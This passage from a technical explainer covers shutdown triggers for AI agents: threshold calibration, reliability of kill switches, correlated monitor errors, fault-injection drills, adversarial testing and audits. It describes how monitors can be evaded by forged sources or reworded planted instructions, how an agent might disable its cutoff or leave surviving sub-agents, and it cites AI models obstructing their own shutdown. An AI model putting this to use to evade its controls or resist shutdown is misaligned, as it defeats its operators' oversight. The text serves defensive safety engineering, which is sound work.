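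The same caution applies to *worst-group* thresholds, which have to meet a limit in every group of users or tasks. Gao describes such a rule for false alarms but didn't test it, because several groups had too few cases. If safe account merges get higher scores than safe address corrections, a single threshold would have to be high enough to limit false alarms on the merges. The trigger would then miss more of the dangerous address corrections. A worst-group limit on misses is safer, because the threshold has to be low enough to catch dangerous runs in the group where they get the lowest scores.

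A separate threshold for each kind of job would avoid this compromise but would need far more data. To be 95% confident that a 5% limit on misses holds in ten groups at once, the company would need 104 dangerous runs in each group instead of 59. The total of 1,040 would take the records agent nearly three years to produce, even if they fell evenly across the groups.

### Recalibrating after an update

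Rescoring a fixed set of old runs can reveal whether the scoring model has changed. If the company replaces the agent, the old runs no longer represent the new agent's behavior, so the company has to collect new ones. This takes minutes for safe runs but months for dangerous ones.

Recalibrating with safe runs alone can weaken the trigger without changing its false-alarm rate. Suppose the new agent explains itself at greater length, and its safe runs score about 10 points higher. To keep false alarms within the same limit, the company raises the threshold from 64 to 74. If the scores of dangerous runs haven't changed, the trigger will now miss the one that scored 67.

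As a precaution, a company can let software lower the threshold but require a person's approval to raise it. Marín and Chaudhary use a rule of this kind in RiskGate, which can tighten its thresholds automatically but can't loosen them. This also prevents an attacker from gradually teaching the system to be more lenient. Marín and Chaudhary admit that such a system can become too restrictive, and random variation alone can cause this. If the company recalibrates every month with 100 new safe runs under the plain 5% rule, and keeps the lowest threshold it has calculated, after a year the trigger will stop about 10% of safe runs even if nothing has changed. Someone should therefore review the threshold regularly, using dangerous runs as well as safe ones.

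### Allowing for change, or refusing to certify

A company can leave room for new kinds of danger in the calibration itself. To keep the overall miss rate at 5% when a share w of dangerous runs may be new, it has to limit misses of the known kinds to

(5% − w)/(1 − w).

If 2% of attacks may be new, the limit is about 3%. At 5%, the trigger must catch every attack of a known kind, and above 5% no threshold can guarantee the result. Choosing w is hard because past runs provide little evidence about attacks nobody has tried yet. Applying the same correction to false alarms would raise the threshold and could cause more misses.

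Continual adjustment removes the need to choose w. Overman and Bayati simulated 300 coding tasks in which the share of sabotaged patches rose from 20% to 80% after the first 100 tasks, then returned to 20% for the last 100. With a 5% target, their method accepted a sabotaged patch in 6.7%, 6.1% and 3.8% of tasks in the three periods. A majority vote among the overseers accepted one in 8.8%, 18.2% and 4.6%, using a threshold that responded more slowly to the change because it was recalculated from all past results.

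That is encouraging evidence for rapid adjustment, but the simulation revealed immediately whether each accepted patch was sabotaged, while a company may not discover fraud until weeks later. Overman and Bayati show that their guarantee still holds under a limited delay, but a delay of D actions adds an allowance of D/n over n actions. For the records agent, a week's delay is 70,000 runs, so this allowance would exceed 5% until the agent had done 1.4 million runs, or about 140 days of work.

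When there is too little data for any of these methods, the safest response is not to certify the trigger. Gao wrote a program that reduces what an evaluator may claim about a monitor when evidence is missing, and none of the four sets of results qualified as a valid alarm policy. But the calibration rule had set an infinite threshold on ST-WebAgentBench, so the uncertified trigger would never fire, leaving the agent free to continue. The company should therefore restrict any agent whose trigger lacks a valid certificate, for example by having the gateway refuse all its changes unless a person approves them.

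### What a larger margin costs

Several of these errors cause too few stops and can stay hidden for a long time, which is a good reason to set thresholds lower than the formulas suggest. A larger margin is especially valuable if the harm is irreversible, because the operator can't use the first mistake to correct the threshold.

But margins on a risk score can be expensive. At a threshold of 64, the records agent's trigger stops 4 of the 100 recorded safe runs and catches three of the five unsafe ones. At 41, it stops 20 safe runs and catches all five unsafe ones. With 10,000 runs a day, lowering the threshold would cause about 1,600 more needless stops, costing $32,000 a day at $20 each. If one run a day is unsafe, it would catch an average of 0.4 more a day. The change pays for itself only if an unsafe run does more than $80,000 of harm, and the company estimates $50,000. However, the catch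 rates are very uncertain because they are based on only five unsafe runs.

The company could use the larger margin only where harm is hardest to undo. Suppose 5% of runs change bank details, and these include a quarter of all dangerous runs. If their scores are distributed like those of other jobs, a threshold of 41 for these runs and 64 for the rest would add 80 needless stops a day, at a cost of $1,600. It would prevent about $5,000 of harm over the same day.

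## How reliable the shutdown mechanism itself is

If a stop fails one time in twenty, its probability of failure on demand is 5%, and a trigger that catches 90% of dangerous runs will halt only 85.5% of them. This probability is hardest to estimate for stops that people rarely use. The gateway cancels the records agent's credential about 100 times a day, mostly because of false alarms, so staff would soon notice if the cancellation stopped working. *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2010) allows engineers to count such shutdowns as tests if their records give as much information as a proper test would.

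Suppose the company also has an emergency cutoff. If the agent keeps editing records after the gateway has cancelled its credential, a separate program sends the firewall a command to cut the agent's network connection. The cutoff may go unused for years, and in that time the program's password for the firewall could expire without any visible sign.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four *safety integrity levels*, or SILs. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives each level's range of failure probabilities for safety functions that act only on demand. Risk reduction is 1 divided by the probability of failure.

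| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The figure covers the whole chain from the sensor to the final action. In one example, the 61508 Association, an industry group, calculates a 0.14% chance that a system of pressure sensors, a controller and shutdown valves will fail. The valves contribute about 75% of that and the controller only 0.2%. In an AI system, the valves correspond to whatever carries out the stop, such as the firewall. If that part is the weakest, improving the program that orders the stop will do little to make the shutdown more reliable.

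The result also depends on how thorough the tests are. When the association assumed that yearly tests would reveal 85% of hidden valve faults and 90% of hidden sensor faults, instead of all of them, the chance of failure rose to 0.34%. The remaining faults stay hidden until someone renews the equipment.

### One channel

A *channel* is one complete path from detecting a problem to stopping the system. Suppose hidden faults disable the company's cutoff at an average rate of λ per year, and a full test every τ years finds and repairs them. The chance that the cutoff has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This chance rises from zero just after one test to about λτ just before the next, so its average is

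probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ/2.

With one hidden fault in ten years, λ is 0.1 per year. The cutoff's average chance of failing when needed is then 0.1 × 1/2 = 5% with yearly tests and 0.1 × (1/12)/2, or about 0.4%, with monthly tests. On these figures alone, switching from yearly to monthly tests would move the cutoff from the SIL 1 range to the SIL 2 range. *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, which derives the formula, uses this approximation when λτ is below 0.01. With yearly tests, λτ is 0.1 and the exact answer is 4.8%, so the approximation slightly overstates the chance of failure.

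The rate λ includes only dangerous faults that stay hidden between tests. If a heartbeat reveals within seconds that the cutoff program has crashed, that crash doesn't count towards λ, although the cutoff still can't work until someone repairs it.

The design of the shutdown mechanism can also make a fault harmless. As Hauge and colleagues explain, losing hydraulic pressure is dangerous if a valve needs pressure to close, but safe if pressure holds the valve open. Likewise, if the firewall lets the agent through only while the cutoff program renews the agent's permission, an expired password will cause a false alarm instead of a hidden fault.

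### Two channels or three

The company could install a second cutoff and let either one stop the agent. If the two fail independently, the chance that both have failed by time t is about (λt)², which averages (λτ)²/3 over the interval. With yearly tests, that average is 0.33%. Multiplying 5% by 5% gives only 0.25%, which is too low because the chances that each cutoff has failed rise together over the interval.

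With three channels, the company can require stop signals from at least two before the system shuts down, which engineers call two-out-of-three *voting*. This fails if any two channels have failed. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of failure is three times as high as for a single pair, or (λτ)² = 1%.

These figures leave out *common-cause failures*, in which one fault disables several channels at once. Engineers often allow for them with a *beta factor*, β, the share of each channel's faults that also disable all the others. The formulas become

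either of two: ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

two of three: ((1 − β)λτ)² + βλτ/2

If β is 10% and the company tests once a year, the first gives 0.27% + 0.50% = 0.77%, and the second gives 0.81% + 0.50% = 1.31%. Shared faults are a tenth of each channel's faults, but they account for almost two-thirds of the risk when either of two channels can stop the agent. With monthly tests, they account for 96% of it, because independent faults then rarely overlap.

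Each arrangement also changes the rate of false alarms, and Ye derives formulas for those caused by faulty equipment. If either of two channels can stop the system, the rate is twice that of one channel. If two channels have to agree, the rate falls to roughly β times that of one channel, because independent faults seldom occur close enough together to stop the system. The last column below assumes that each channel causes one false alarm a year.

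| Arrangement | Failure on demand, yearly tests | Failure on demand, monthly tests | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 5% | 0.42% | 1 |
| Either of two | 0.77% | 0.04% | 2 |
| Two of three | 1.3% | 0.05% | About 0.1 |
| Both of two | About 10% | About 0.8% | About 0.1 |

Requiring both of two channels to agree reduces false alarms but makes the stop less reliable than a single channel. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both problems but requires a third channel. Its advantage may be slightly smaller than the table suggests, because a fault shared by any two of the three channels can defeat the vote. The 61508 Association multiplies β by 1.5 for this arrangement, raising the yearly figure to about 1.5%.

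The company can also test its two cutoffs six months apart instead of on the same day. According to *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, this reduces the independent part of the risk by 38%. If staff who find one cutoff broken always check the other immediately, a shared fault will last at most six months. Together these changes lower the figure for either of two from 0.77% to about 0.4% without extra tests.

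The program that counts the monitors' votes can also fail. *More Agents, More Reliable* (2026), which applies the beta factor to groups of AI agents, shows that adding agents can't reduce the failure rate below that of the voting step. If the vote-counting program fails one time in 100, the system would still have a 1% chance of failure even with a hundred perfect monitors.

### What AI safeguards share

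A β of 10% is at the high end for well-designed redundant equipment, for which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical values of 1% to 10%. It gives higher values for components that share their environment, design or maintenance, and safeguards for AI systems often share all three.

| Shared part | How one fault can defeat two safeguards |
|---|---|
| Base model | The same misleading text fools both monitors |
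| Credentials | An expired administrator password blocks both stops |
| Logs | Both monitors read the same altered or missing entries |
| Network | An outage prevents both stop orders from arriving |

A monitor can also share weaknesses with the system it watches. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns that this can happen when a robot and its safeguard both rely on large AI models, and calls for ways to measure the shared risk.

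### How often monitors make the same mistake

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how often AI models make errors of judgement on the same cases. They did not test whether a firewall or a cancelled credential actually stopped anything. A monitor's bad judgement differs from a hidden fault because a yearly test won't repair it. But as with shared faults, a second monitor adds less protection if it tends to miss the same dangerous runs as the first.

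*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards that approve or block an agent's actions before they happen. Four language models and a set of 174 text-matching rules judged 1,119 actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. Two of the models each missed 10.5% of those 560. If their errors were independent, about 1.1% would have gotten past both models, but 5.2% did. In the beta-factor model, that corresponds to a β of about 46%.

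Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers,

n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(average miss rate),

where the average is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For this pair, n is ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105, or about 1.3. Any two of the models were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers when Yang counted only actions that the safeguards blocked outright. Choosing models from different companies helped little.

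Pairing a model with text-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, but the rules and one of the models together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Yang doesn't claim that the errors are independent, because the results failed a stricter statistical test. The developers had tuned or corrected the rules using two of the three data sets. On the third, which covered cloud services and other unfamiliar areas, the rules alone missed 53%. Nobody in the study tried to evade the rules, but an attacker who had read them probably could.

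Improving one safeguard's score may not help the safeguards together catch more dangerous actions. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's misses fell by 20%, but at least one of the models had already caught every action that the new rules caught. A monitor's score also depends on how evaluators count referrals to a person. One model missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if a referral counted as a catch and 9.8% if it didn't. A company should therefore count referrals as catches only if someone will answer them in time.

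Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges provided only as much evidence as about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item in the whole test. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent ones.

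Disagreement between monitors is a weak alarm because monitors can be wrong about the same cases. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) tested two agents that sort cases by how serious they are. Both agents were wrong in 13.4% of cases. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened in 3.8%. Of the errors that understated the danger, 91% occurred when the agents agreed.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random guessing would have produced 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Answering exam questions is very different from monitoring an agent, though, and part of the overlap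 could come from questions that are hard for every model. In his own tests, Yang found that difficulty might explain 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how he measured it.

Whether monitors fail together may depend more on what they read than on which model they use. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested this with an agent that pays invoices. Each of twelve monitors paired one of four small language models with one of three sources of evidence: the emailed invoice, the company's own record of the supplier, or the supplier's website. When an attacker forged a source, the monitors that read it approved the fraud and the others generally didn't. Across all attacks, sharing a source predicted which monitors failed together (a rank correlation of 0.70), while sharing a base model did not (0.01).

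This doesn't necessarily contradict Yang's results, because all of Yang's models read the same text and so shared a source. Stronger models don't help much against forged evidence either. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra misjudged payments whenever, and only when, the attacker had altered the record they were reading.

Zanolini recommends counting sources instead of votes, so that a payment goes ahead only if the monitors approving it have read at least two different sources. In the main test, this rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best vote-counting rule, and both let through about 0.1% of frauds. But in one attack, planted text led ten of the twelve monitors to reject correct payments, and the other two had both read the invoice. Any rule that let those two approve a payment would also have approved a forged invoice. Adding a simple program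 that compares the payment with the company's records fixed this for the attacks tested, because planted text can't influence the program. Zanolini worked alone, using invented payments, so the exact rates may not carry over to other tasks.

### Where the hardware formulas break down

The formulas in IEC 61508 assume that parallel channels are identical and that times to failure follow an exponential distribution, as Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*. An exponential distribution means a constant failure rate, so a part that has worked for five years is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one. Assuming a constant rate is a simplification even for some hardware.

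It fits software badly because a programming mistake is present from the day someone writes it and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. Engineers call this a *systematic* failure, a category that also includes failures from design errors, bad installation and maintenance mistakes. Two copies of the same cutoff program share the mistake, so β is 100% for that fault.

Hauge and colleagues report that IEC 61508 requires engineers to quantify random hardware failures but to handle systematic failures qualitatively, by avoiding and reducing them. The standard quantifies part of the systematic failures, though, through the beta factor for hardware. It also calls for safety work at every stage of a system's life, from specification to operation. A calculated failure rate in the SIL 2 range is therefore no evidence that the software is good enough for SIL 2.

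Hauge and colleagues think engineers should estimate systematic failures as well, because these can be the main reason a safety system fails. They note that manufacturers often predict failure rates ten or more times lower than plants have experienced, partly because the manufacturers leave out failures that they blame on the operator. Their own method adds an allowance for faults that no routine test will reveal:

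probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ/2 + P

A valve might close in every test but lack the force to close against the high pressure of a real emergency. Similarly, the company's cutoff could work on an idle agent but fail when the firewall is handling thousands of requests a second. If P is 2%, the total is 2.4% with monthly tests and can't fall below 2% even with daily ones. Getting it below 2% requires a more realistic test or a better design.

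The formulas also treat the emergency and the fault as unrelated, but an AI agent can cause both. Suppose that in one emergency out of ten, the agent or an attacker first tries to disable the cutoff, and succeeds half the time. That adds 5 percentage points to the chance of failure, more than ten times the 0.4% calculated for monthly tests. A scheduled test would almost certainly miss the problem if the cutoff were disabled for only a few minutes. There is no failure rate from past equipment for this kind of sabotage, and a more capable model could succeed more often.

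Some of the conclusions hold even if the failure rate isn't constant. Frequent tests are worthwhile because a hidden fault, whatever its cause, can last only until the next test that would reveal it. Software faults usually come from changes, so the company should also test the cutoff after every update to the agent, the firewall or the program that connects them. Letting either of two channels stop the agent produces at least as many false alarms as using one channel alone, while requiring both to agree produces no more than one channel would. Shared faults still limit the benefit of an extra channel, although nobody can reliably estimate β for a new combination of AI safeguards.

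The company can reduce β without knowing its value. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, recommends protection channels that differ in what they measure, the technology they use, the route their signals take, how they act and their power supply. For the records agent, the second cutoff could be a fixed limit inside the database that locks the agent's account after 1,000 changes in an hour. It would count changes instead of using a risk score, and it wouldn't need the firewall or its password. A different administrator should control it, so that one stolen account can't disable both.

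## Testing triggers and shutdown under faults and attack

The company now has a gateway, a network cutoff and a limit inside the database, and it needs evidence that they will stop the agent in a real emergency. It can test them in stages, starting with the one that takes the least effort. First, it replays recorded runs through the trigger. Then it stages dangerous events while the monitors are live. Finally, it runs full drills, which end only when someone outside the system has confirmed the safe state.

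### From replay to full drill

Before a replay, the company locks everything that affects the trigger's decisions, including the threshold, the version of the scoring model and how often that model processes the log. It then replays runs it didn't use for calibration. If someone adjusts the threshold after seeing the results, those runs become calibration data, and the next test needs new ones. The scoring model should also receive the log entries one at a time. If it can process a whole run at once, it may detect a danger that it would have detected too late in real use.

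False alarms are easy to measure this way because safe runs are plentiful. The records agent completes 2,000 runs in about five hours, nearly all of them safe. If the true false-alarm rate is about 4%, the rate measured on that many runs will usually be within one percentage point of it. But a replay doesn't involve the stop and can't show how the agent would have reacted to being stopped. If the trigger halted the original run, the recording ends there, so nobody can tell whether a higher threshold would have allowed any harm.

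In the next stage, testers insert known dangerous events into a copy of the database. A script might overwrite 2,000 records or change the bank details in 40, or a test message might contain a planted instruction. For each event, the testers note whether the trigger fired and how many harmful changes got through first. The number of changes matters because, as Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* explains, an agent can search, fetch data and hand work to another agent within a single cycle, so a check that waits for a threshold may come after the decisions that did the damage. Staged events include only dangers somebody thought of, and an agent may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested.

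A full drill measures the whole response time, so the gateway's report that it has stopped the agent isn't enough to end the drill. Suppose the gateway reports that it cancelled the credential after three seconds, but the database's log shows changes arriving for 14 seconds. The drill has failed even though the agent stopped, because the company's threshold of 730 changes allowed for only 10 seconds. In the worst case, the gateway fires when the true count is already 800, and another 14 seconds at 20 changes a second would take the total to 1,080, past the 1,000 at which serious harm begins.

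Someone with a separate account should therefore read the database's log, check the queue and the running programs, and try the old credential from another machine. The check must also cover scheduled jobs, because ten minutes without activity doesn't rule out a job set to run at midnight.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay at the locked threshold | False alarms and misses on recorded behaviour | Whether the stop works |
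| Staged events | Whether the live monitors react, and how much harm comes first | How they handle dangers nobody staged |
| Full drill | Whether the system reaches its safe state in time | How the stop copes with faults and attacks that the drill left out |

Drills on a copy can miss faults in the real equipment, such as an expired firewall password. The company could give a test agent its own dummy records but route it through the production gateway and firewall. The Indian Express (2026) points out that stopping an AI system abruptly can disrupt other services connected to it, so testers should start at a quiet hour and note what else stops. If the stop depends on a supervisor pressing a button, some drills should be unannounced, since she will respond faster when she expects one.

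Stanford Law School cites experiments in which AI models obstructed their own shutdown, so a stop must not depend on the model's cooperation. To test this, the company can replace the agent with a script that ignores every request to stop and keeps sending changes until something else blocks it. If the shutdown works with the real agent but fails with the script, it was relying on the agent to exit when asked.

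### Faults to inject

A real emergency may coincide with a broken monitor or a busy network, and may have caused either problem. *Fault injection* means breaking parts of the system on purpose to see whether the stop still works. The company should decide what counts as a pass before each drill. It should break each part while the test agent is making changes, because an idle system is much easier to stop.

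| Fault | How to inject it | The drill passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed monitor | Kill the monitor; in a second drill, freeze its checking but let its heartbeat continue | The gateway refuses changes within 15 seconds both times |
| Late or missing logs | Delay log entries by a minute, then withhold them | The gateway treats the last score as missing and refuses changes |
| Lost network | Cut the link between the cutoff program and the firewall | The agent's access expires, and staff can still log in to make repairs |
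| Revoked credential that still works | Reuse it on a connection opened before the stop, and through older interfaces | The database refuses every request |
| Surviving copies | Before the stop, have the test agent start a sub-agent and give it a credential | No program makes further changes on the agent's behalf |
| Queued actions | Leave a dozen edits and a dummy payment in the queue | None goes through, and the queue is saved for inspection |
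| Burst above the design rate | Send 60 changes a second instead of 20 | The gateway holds the rate to 20, and the total stays below 1,000 |

Some of these drills may fail at first because the design lacks the part they test. The network drill, for example, passes only if the firewall blocks the agent when its permission is not regularly renewed.

Testers are most likely to overlook copies that survive the shutdown. Stanford Law School criticises a risk-management guide from the University of California, Berkeley, for treating the agent as a single program during shutdown, when it may already have given tasks and access keys to other programs. Testers can't find out whether those programs keep running if their test agent works alone.

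The burst drill is worth repeating at increasing rates until something breaks. If the gateway enforces its limit at 200 requests a second but crashes at 300, the company knows how much margin it has and can test again after the next model update. It should also test combinations of faults, since a burst of requests can crash the monitor and delay the logs at the same time. The seven faults make 21 pairs, and the company should start with the pairs likely to share a cause.

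### How many drills are enough

The rule that links safe runs to a false-alarm budget also applies to drills. The table gives the highest failure rate still plausible, at 95% confidence, when every drill has passed.

| Drills, all passed | Failure rate is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The first row matters for policy because, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, California's expert panel wants large developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency. One successful demonstration proves that a shutdown is possible, but it is almost no evidence that the shutdown is reliable. Such a requirement therefore needs to state how many drills the developer must run and under what conditions.

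At one drill a week, 299 drills would take nearly six years. An automated drill every ten minutes would complete 299 in about two days and 2,995 in three weeks. Frequent drills can therefore provide strong evidence that the stops that are easiest to automate, such as cancelling a credential, work. Powering down a data centre 299 times is impractical, so claims about the broadest stops have to rely on tests of their parts and a few full drills.

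If one drill fails, the company has to count the failure and run more drills. It would need 473 drills instead of 299 to support a failure rate below 1%, and 4,742 instead of 2,995 to support one below 0.1%. If engineers repair the fault, the company should restart the count from zero, because the earlier drills tested a different system. It should also restart the count after any update that could affect the stop.

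The drills also have to cover the condition that the claim is about. If the company spreads 299 drills evenly over the seven faults, each fault gets about 43, which is only enough to support a claim that the failure rate for that fault is below about 7%. Supporting a claim of below 1% for every fault would take 2,093 drills.

The cutoff still needs regular drills after passing many in quick succession. A cutoff whose password expires every 90 days could pass all 2,995 drills in a three-week series and stop working the following month. The series measures how often a working cutoff fails when someone uses it, but measuring how often it breaks between uses requires a longer period of observation. The estimate that monthly tests would leave the cutoff with a 0.4% chance of failure assumed one hidden fault every ten years. Showing with 95% confidence that faults are no more frequent than that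 would take 30 years of operation without a hidden fault.

For ordinary hardware, data from similar equipment can shorten the wait, but The 61508 Association's *Reliability* cautions that failure rates for similar parts often vary by up to a factor of three in either direction. A new AI gateway may have no comparable records.

### Partial proof tests

Vatn's (2022) lecture notes on safety systems, *TPK4120*, distinguish two kinds of test. A *diagnostic test*, such as the heartbeat, is an automatic check that covers part of the system and reports faults soon after they occur. A *proof test*, such as a drill of the cutoff, is done periodically to reveal hidden faults that the diagnostics miss.

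A proof test may cover less than it seems to. Suppose the company's monthly test logs in to the firewall and sends the command to block the agent, but cancels the command before the firewall carries it out, to avoid disturbing anyone. The test would reveal an expired password, but not that the firewall blocks only new connections and leaves existing ones open.

The 61508 Association calls the faults that escape both kinds of test *residual*. Only renewing the equipment, or testing it completely, removes them. The probability of failure on demand then has two parts:

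λ₁τ/2 + λ₂M/2

Here λ₁ is the yearly rate of faults that the partial test can find, and τ is the time between partial tests. λ₂ is the yearly rate of residual faults, and M is the time between renewals or complete tests. Suppose the cutoff still develops one hidden fault every ten years, and the partial test can find 80% of these faults. Then λ₁ is 0.08 and λ₂ is 0.02.

| Partial test | Complete test | Probability of failure on demand |
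|---|---|---|
| Monthly | Every five years | 5.3% |
| Daily | Every five years | 5.0% |
| Monthly | Every year | 1.3% |
| Not needed | Every month | 0.4% |

Running the partial test every day instead of every month hardly helps, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from faults it can't detect. A complete drill once a year reduces the risk by about three-quarters. Without complete drills, the chance that there is a fault the partial test can't detect keeps growing, reaching about 18% after ten years.

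Replacing a worn valve removes the fault, but reinstalling the same program with the same settings brings back the same mistake. For such software faults, the company has to depend on complete tests.

Vatn notes that the formulas also assume every test leaves the system as good as new, but a careless test can leave it worse. Someone might disable the cutoff so that a drill doesn't disturb other staff, then forget to turn it back on. Each drill should therefore end with a small test that confirms the cutoff is back in service.

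### Why the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker

Calibration and repeated drills cannot limit how often a determined attacker succeeds. The calibration formulas assume that the next run comes from the same source as the recorded runs, but an attacker chooses what to send after the company has fixed the threshold and can select inputs that get past the trigger.

Suppose the trigger misses 5% of the attacks that the company staged, and a real attacker keeps rewording a planted instruction until one version works. If each version has an independent 5% chance of working, the attacker has about a 51% chance of success within 14 attempts and 95% within 59. The attacker can then reuse the successful version, and the trigger may miss it every time, even though the 5% figure was correct for the staged attacks.

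The company can limit the number of attempts by blocking an account after three alarms, which lowers the attacker's chance of success to about 14% per account. This protection disappears if the attacker can open new accounts freely, or can practise on a copy of the scoring model, where nobody sees the alarms.

The company therefore also needs *adversarial testing*, in which skilled people try to cause harm without triggering the stop. A successful attack proves there is a weakness, but a series of failed attacks is harder to interpret, because a more skilled attacker, or the same testers with another week, might have succeeded.

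It is safer to tell the testers how the defence works, including the threshold and the scoring model's instructions, since an attacker may learn these details from a leak or by trial and error. If the company can afford a second team that doesn't have this information, comparing the two teams' results will show how much the defence relies on secrecy. A trigger that stops 95% of the uninformed team's attacks but only 40% of the informed team's will probably become much weaker if these details leak.

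### What a test report should include

A detection figure is useful only if it was measured at the threshold in use. One monitor that Gao audited ranked cases well but caught no harmful ones at its calibrated threshold, and reporting only the ranking would have hidden this. Readers also need to know how much effort the testers made and what they knew about the defence.

A useful entry for the records agent might read like this (the numbers are invented). At a threshold of 64, two testers who had read the scoring model's instructions spent 40 hours each and made 120 attempts. In 31 of those attempts the agent began a harmful change, and the trigger stopped 22 of them before the agent had altered ten records. The testers took six hours to find the first attack that got past the trigger. That time is more useful to an operator than the 71% detection rate, because the testers' attempts built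 on one another and so weren't a random sample.

An American audit shows how testers can state the limits of their work. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would give out information that could help someone carry out an attack. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the investigators got past each platform's safeguards in less than 12 hours. GAO added that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. It also agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured a single point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and couldn't support comparisons between the platforms.

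These tests covered refusals and account suspensions, not a shutdown trigger, but the same limits would apply. GAO withheld its investigators' prompts and methods, which was reasonable given the subject but prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. An operator can partly solve this problem by publishing the results and giving the methods only to an auditor.

### When an attacker presses the switch

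An attacker may want to stop the agent. The Indian Express notes that hackers could take over a kill switch and use it themselves, a concern people have also raised about similar switches in smartphones. Testers should try to stop the agent with a forged order, a copy of an old genuine order, and an order sent from an ordinary employee's stolen account. The switch passes if it rejects all three and alerts someone, and if a genuine order still works during these attempts.

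For most systems, it is better to let one person stop the agent and require two to restart it. Requiring two people to approve every stop would defend against a single stolen account, but the stop would fail if either person were unavailable, just as it can when two channels must agree. When stopping the agent could hurt someone, as with an agent that controls a building's cooling, the company may need stronger protection against false stop orders.

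The attacker can also make safe runs look dangerous without touching the switch, perhaps by filling customer messages with text that the scoring model rates as dangerous. At $20 a stop, 500 such messages a day would cost the company $10,000. Staff might also respond to the false stops by turning the trigger off, which could be the attacker's real aim. No threshold will prevent this completely, so testers should measure how far the disruption can spread. A message from one customer should halt only the runs that process it.

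Vatn uses separate terms for a false activation of one channel, of the whole safety function and of the process it protects. If two of three monitors must agree before the agent stops, an attacker who fools one causes no shutdown but then needs to fool only one more. A test that counts only shutdowns would miss the first false signal, so testers should count each monitor's false signals too.

### Restarting

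Restarting needs its own drill because a hasty restart can undo a successful stop. The company should try to restart the agent while the cause of the shutdown is still present, for example with a planted instruction left in a customer's message. The system should block the restart until someone has identified the cause, repaired any half-finished work, reviewed the queue and issued a new credential. The testers then check that the old credential still doesn't work and that none of the queued edits went through during the restart.

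An investigation is much easier if the stop preserves evidence. Stanford Law School recommends that a kill switch save the agent's state and keep logs that nobody can alter, and that a separate control reverse the agent's changes and isolate it. To test all of this in a drill, someone who wasn't involved can try to work out from the saved records what the test agent did, and to restore the database to its earlier state.

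UA.News reports that California's November proposals would have officials lift a shutdown order once the imminent danger had passed, and would require an investigation after each order. An operator's own restart rule should require the investigation before the restart. A halted agent poses little immediate danger whatever caused the stop, so the lack of immediate danger is poor evidence that it is safe to restart.

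At 10,000 runs a day, a three-hour stop leaves about 1,250 jobs waiting. If the agent receives them all at once, the burst may set off the trigger again, and staff may be tempted to raise the threshold to clear the queue. In the drill, the company should release the jobs at the normal rate, starting with those that only read records, and confirm that the trigger works before letting the agent write to records again.

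### Independent verification

An operator that tests its own shutdown chooses the faults, the timing and what counts as a pass, and it loses money whenever a drill interrupts the service. An executive order that California's governor signed in September 2026 asked experts to consider having an independent organisation keep verifying that a kill switch works, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish criteria for such organisations, as Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports.

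An outside auditor still has a conflict of interest if the company can replace it the next year. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. CalMatters reports that the state's panel suggested licensing auditors and having officials assign evaluations to them. Auditors would then have less incentive to please the company, but they would still need its help to access its systems.

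For the records agent, the verifier should choose some of the faults and the time of the drill, and keep a set of dangerous test runs that the company has never seen. Once the company has seen those runs, it may tune the trigger to them, so the verifier needs a fresh set each time. The verifier should also confirm the safe state through its own access to the database's log. If it relies on the company's dashboard, a fault in the dashboard could mislead both.

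## Triggers that halt training or withhold a release

The company that uses the records agent can stop it, but does not control the developer that trains the underlying model. The developer can set its own, slower trigger. It tests each new model for a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks without help, and compares the result with a threshold agreed beforehand. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must pause training or withhold the release until it has added stronger safeguards.

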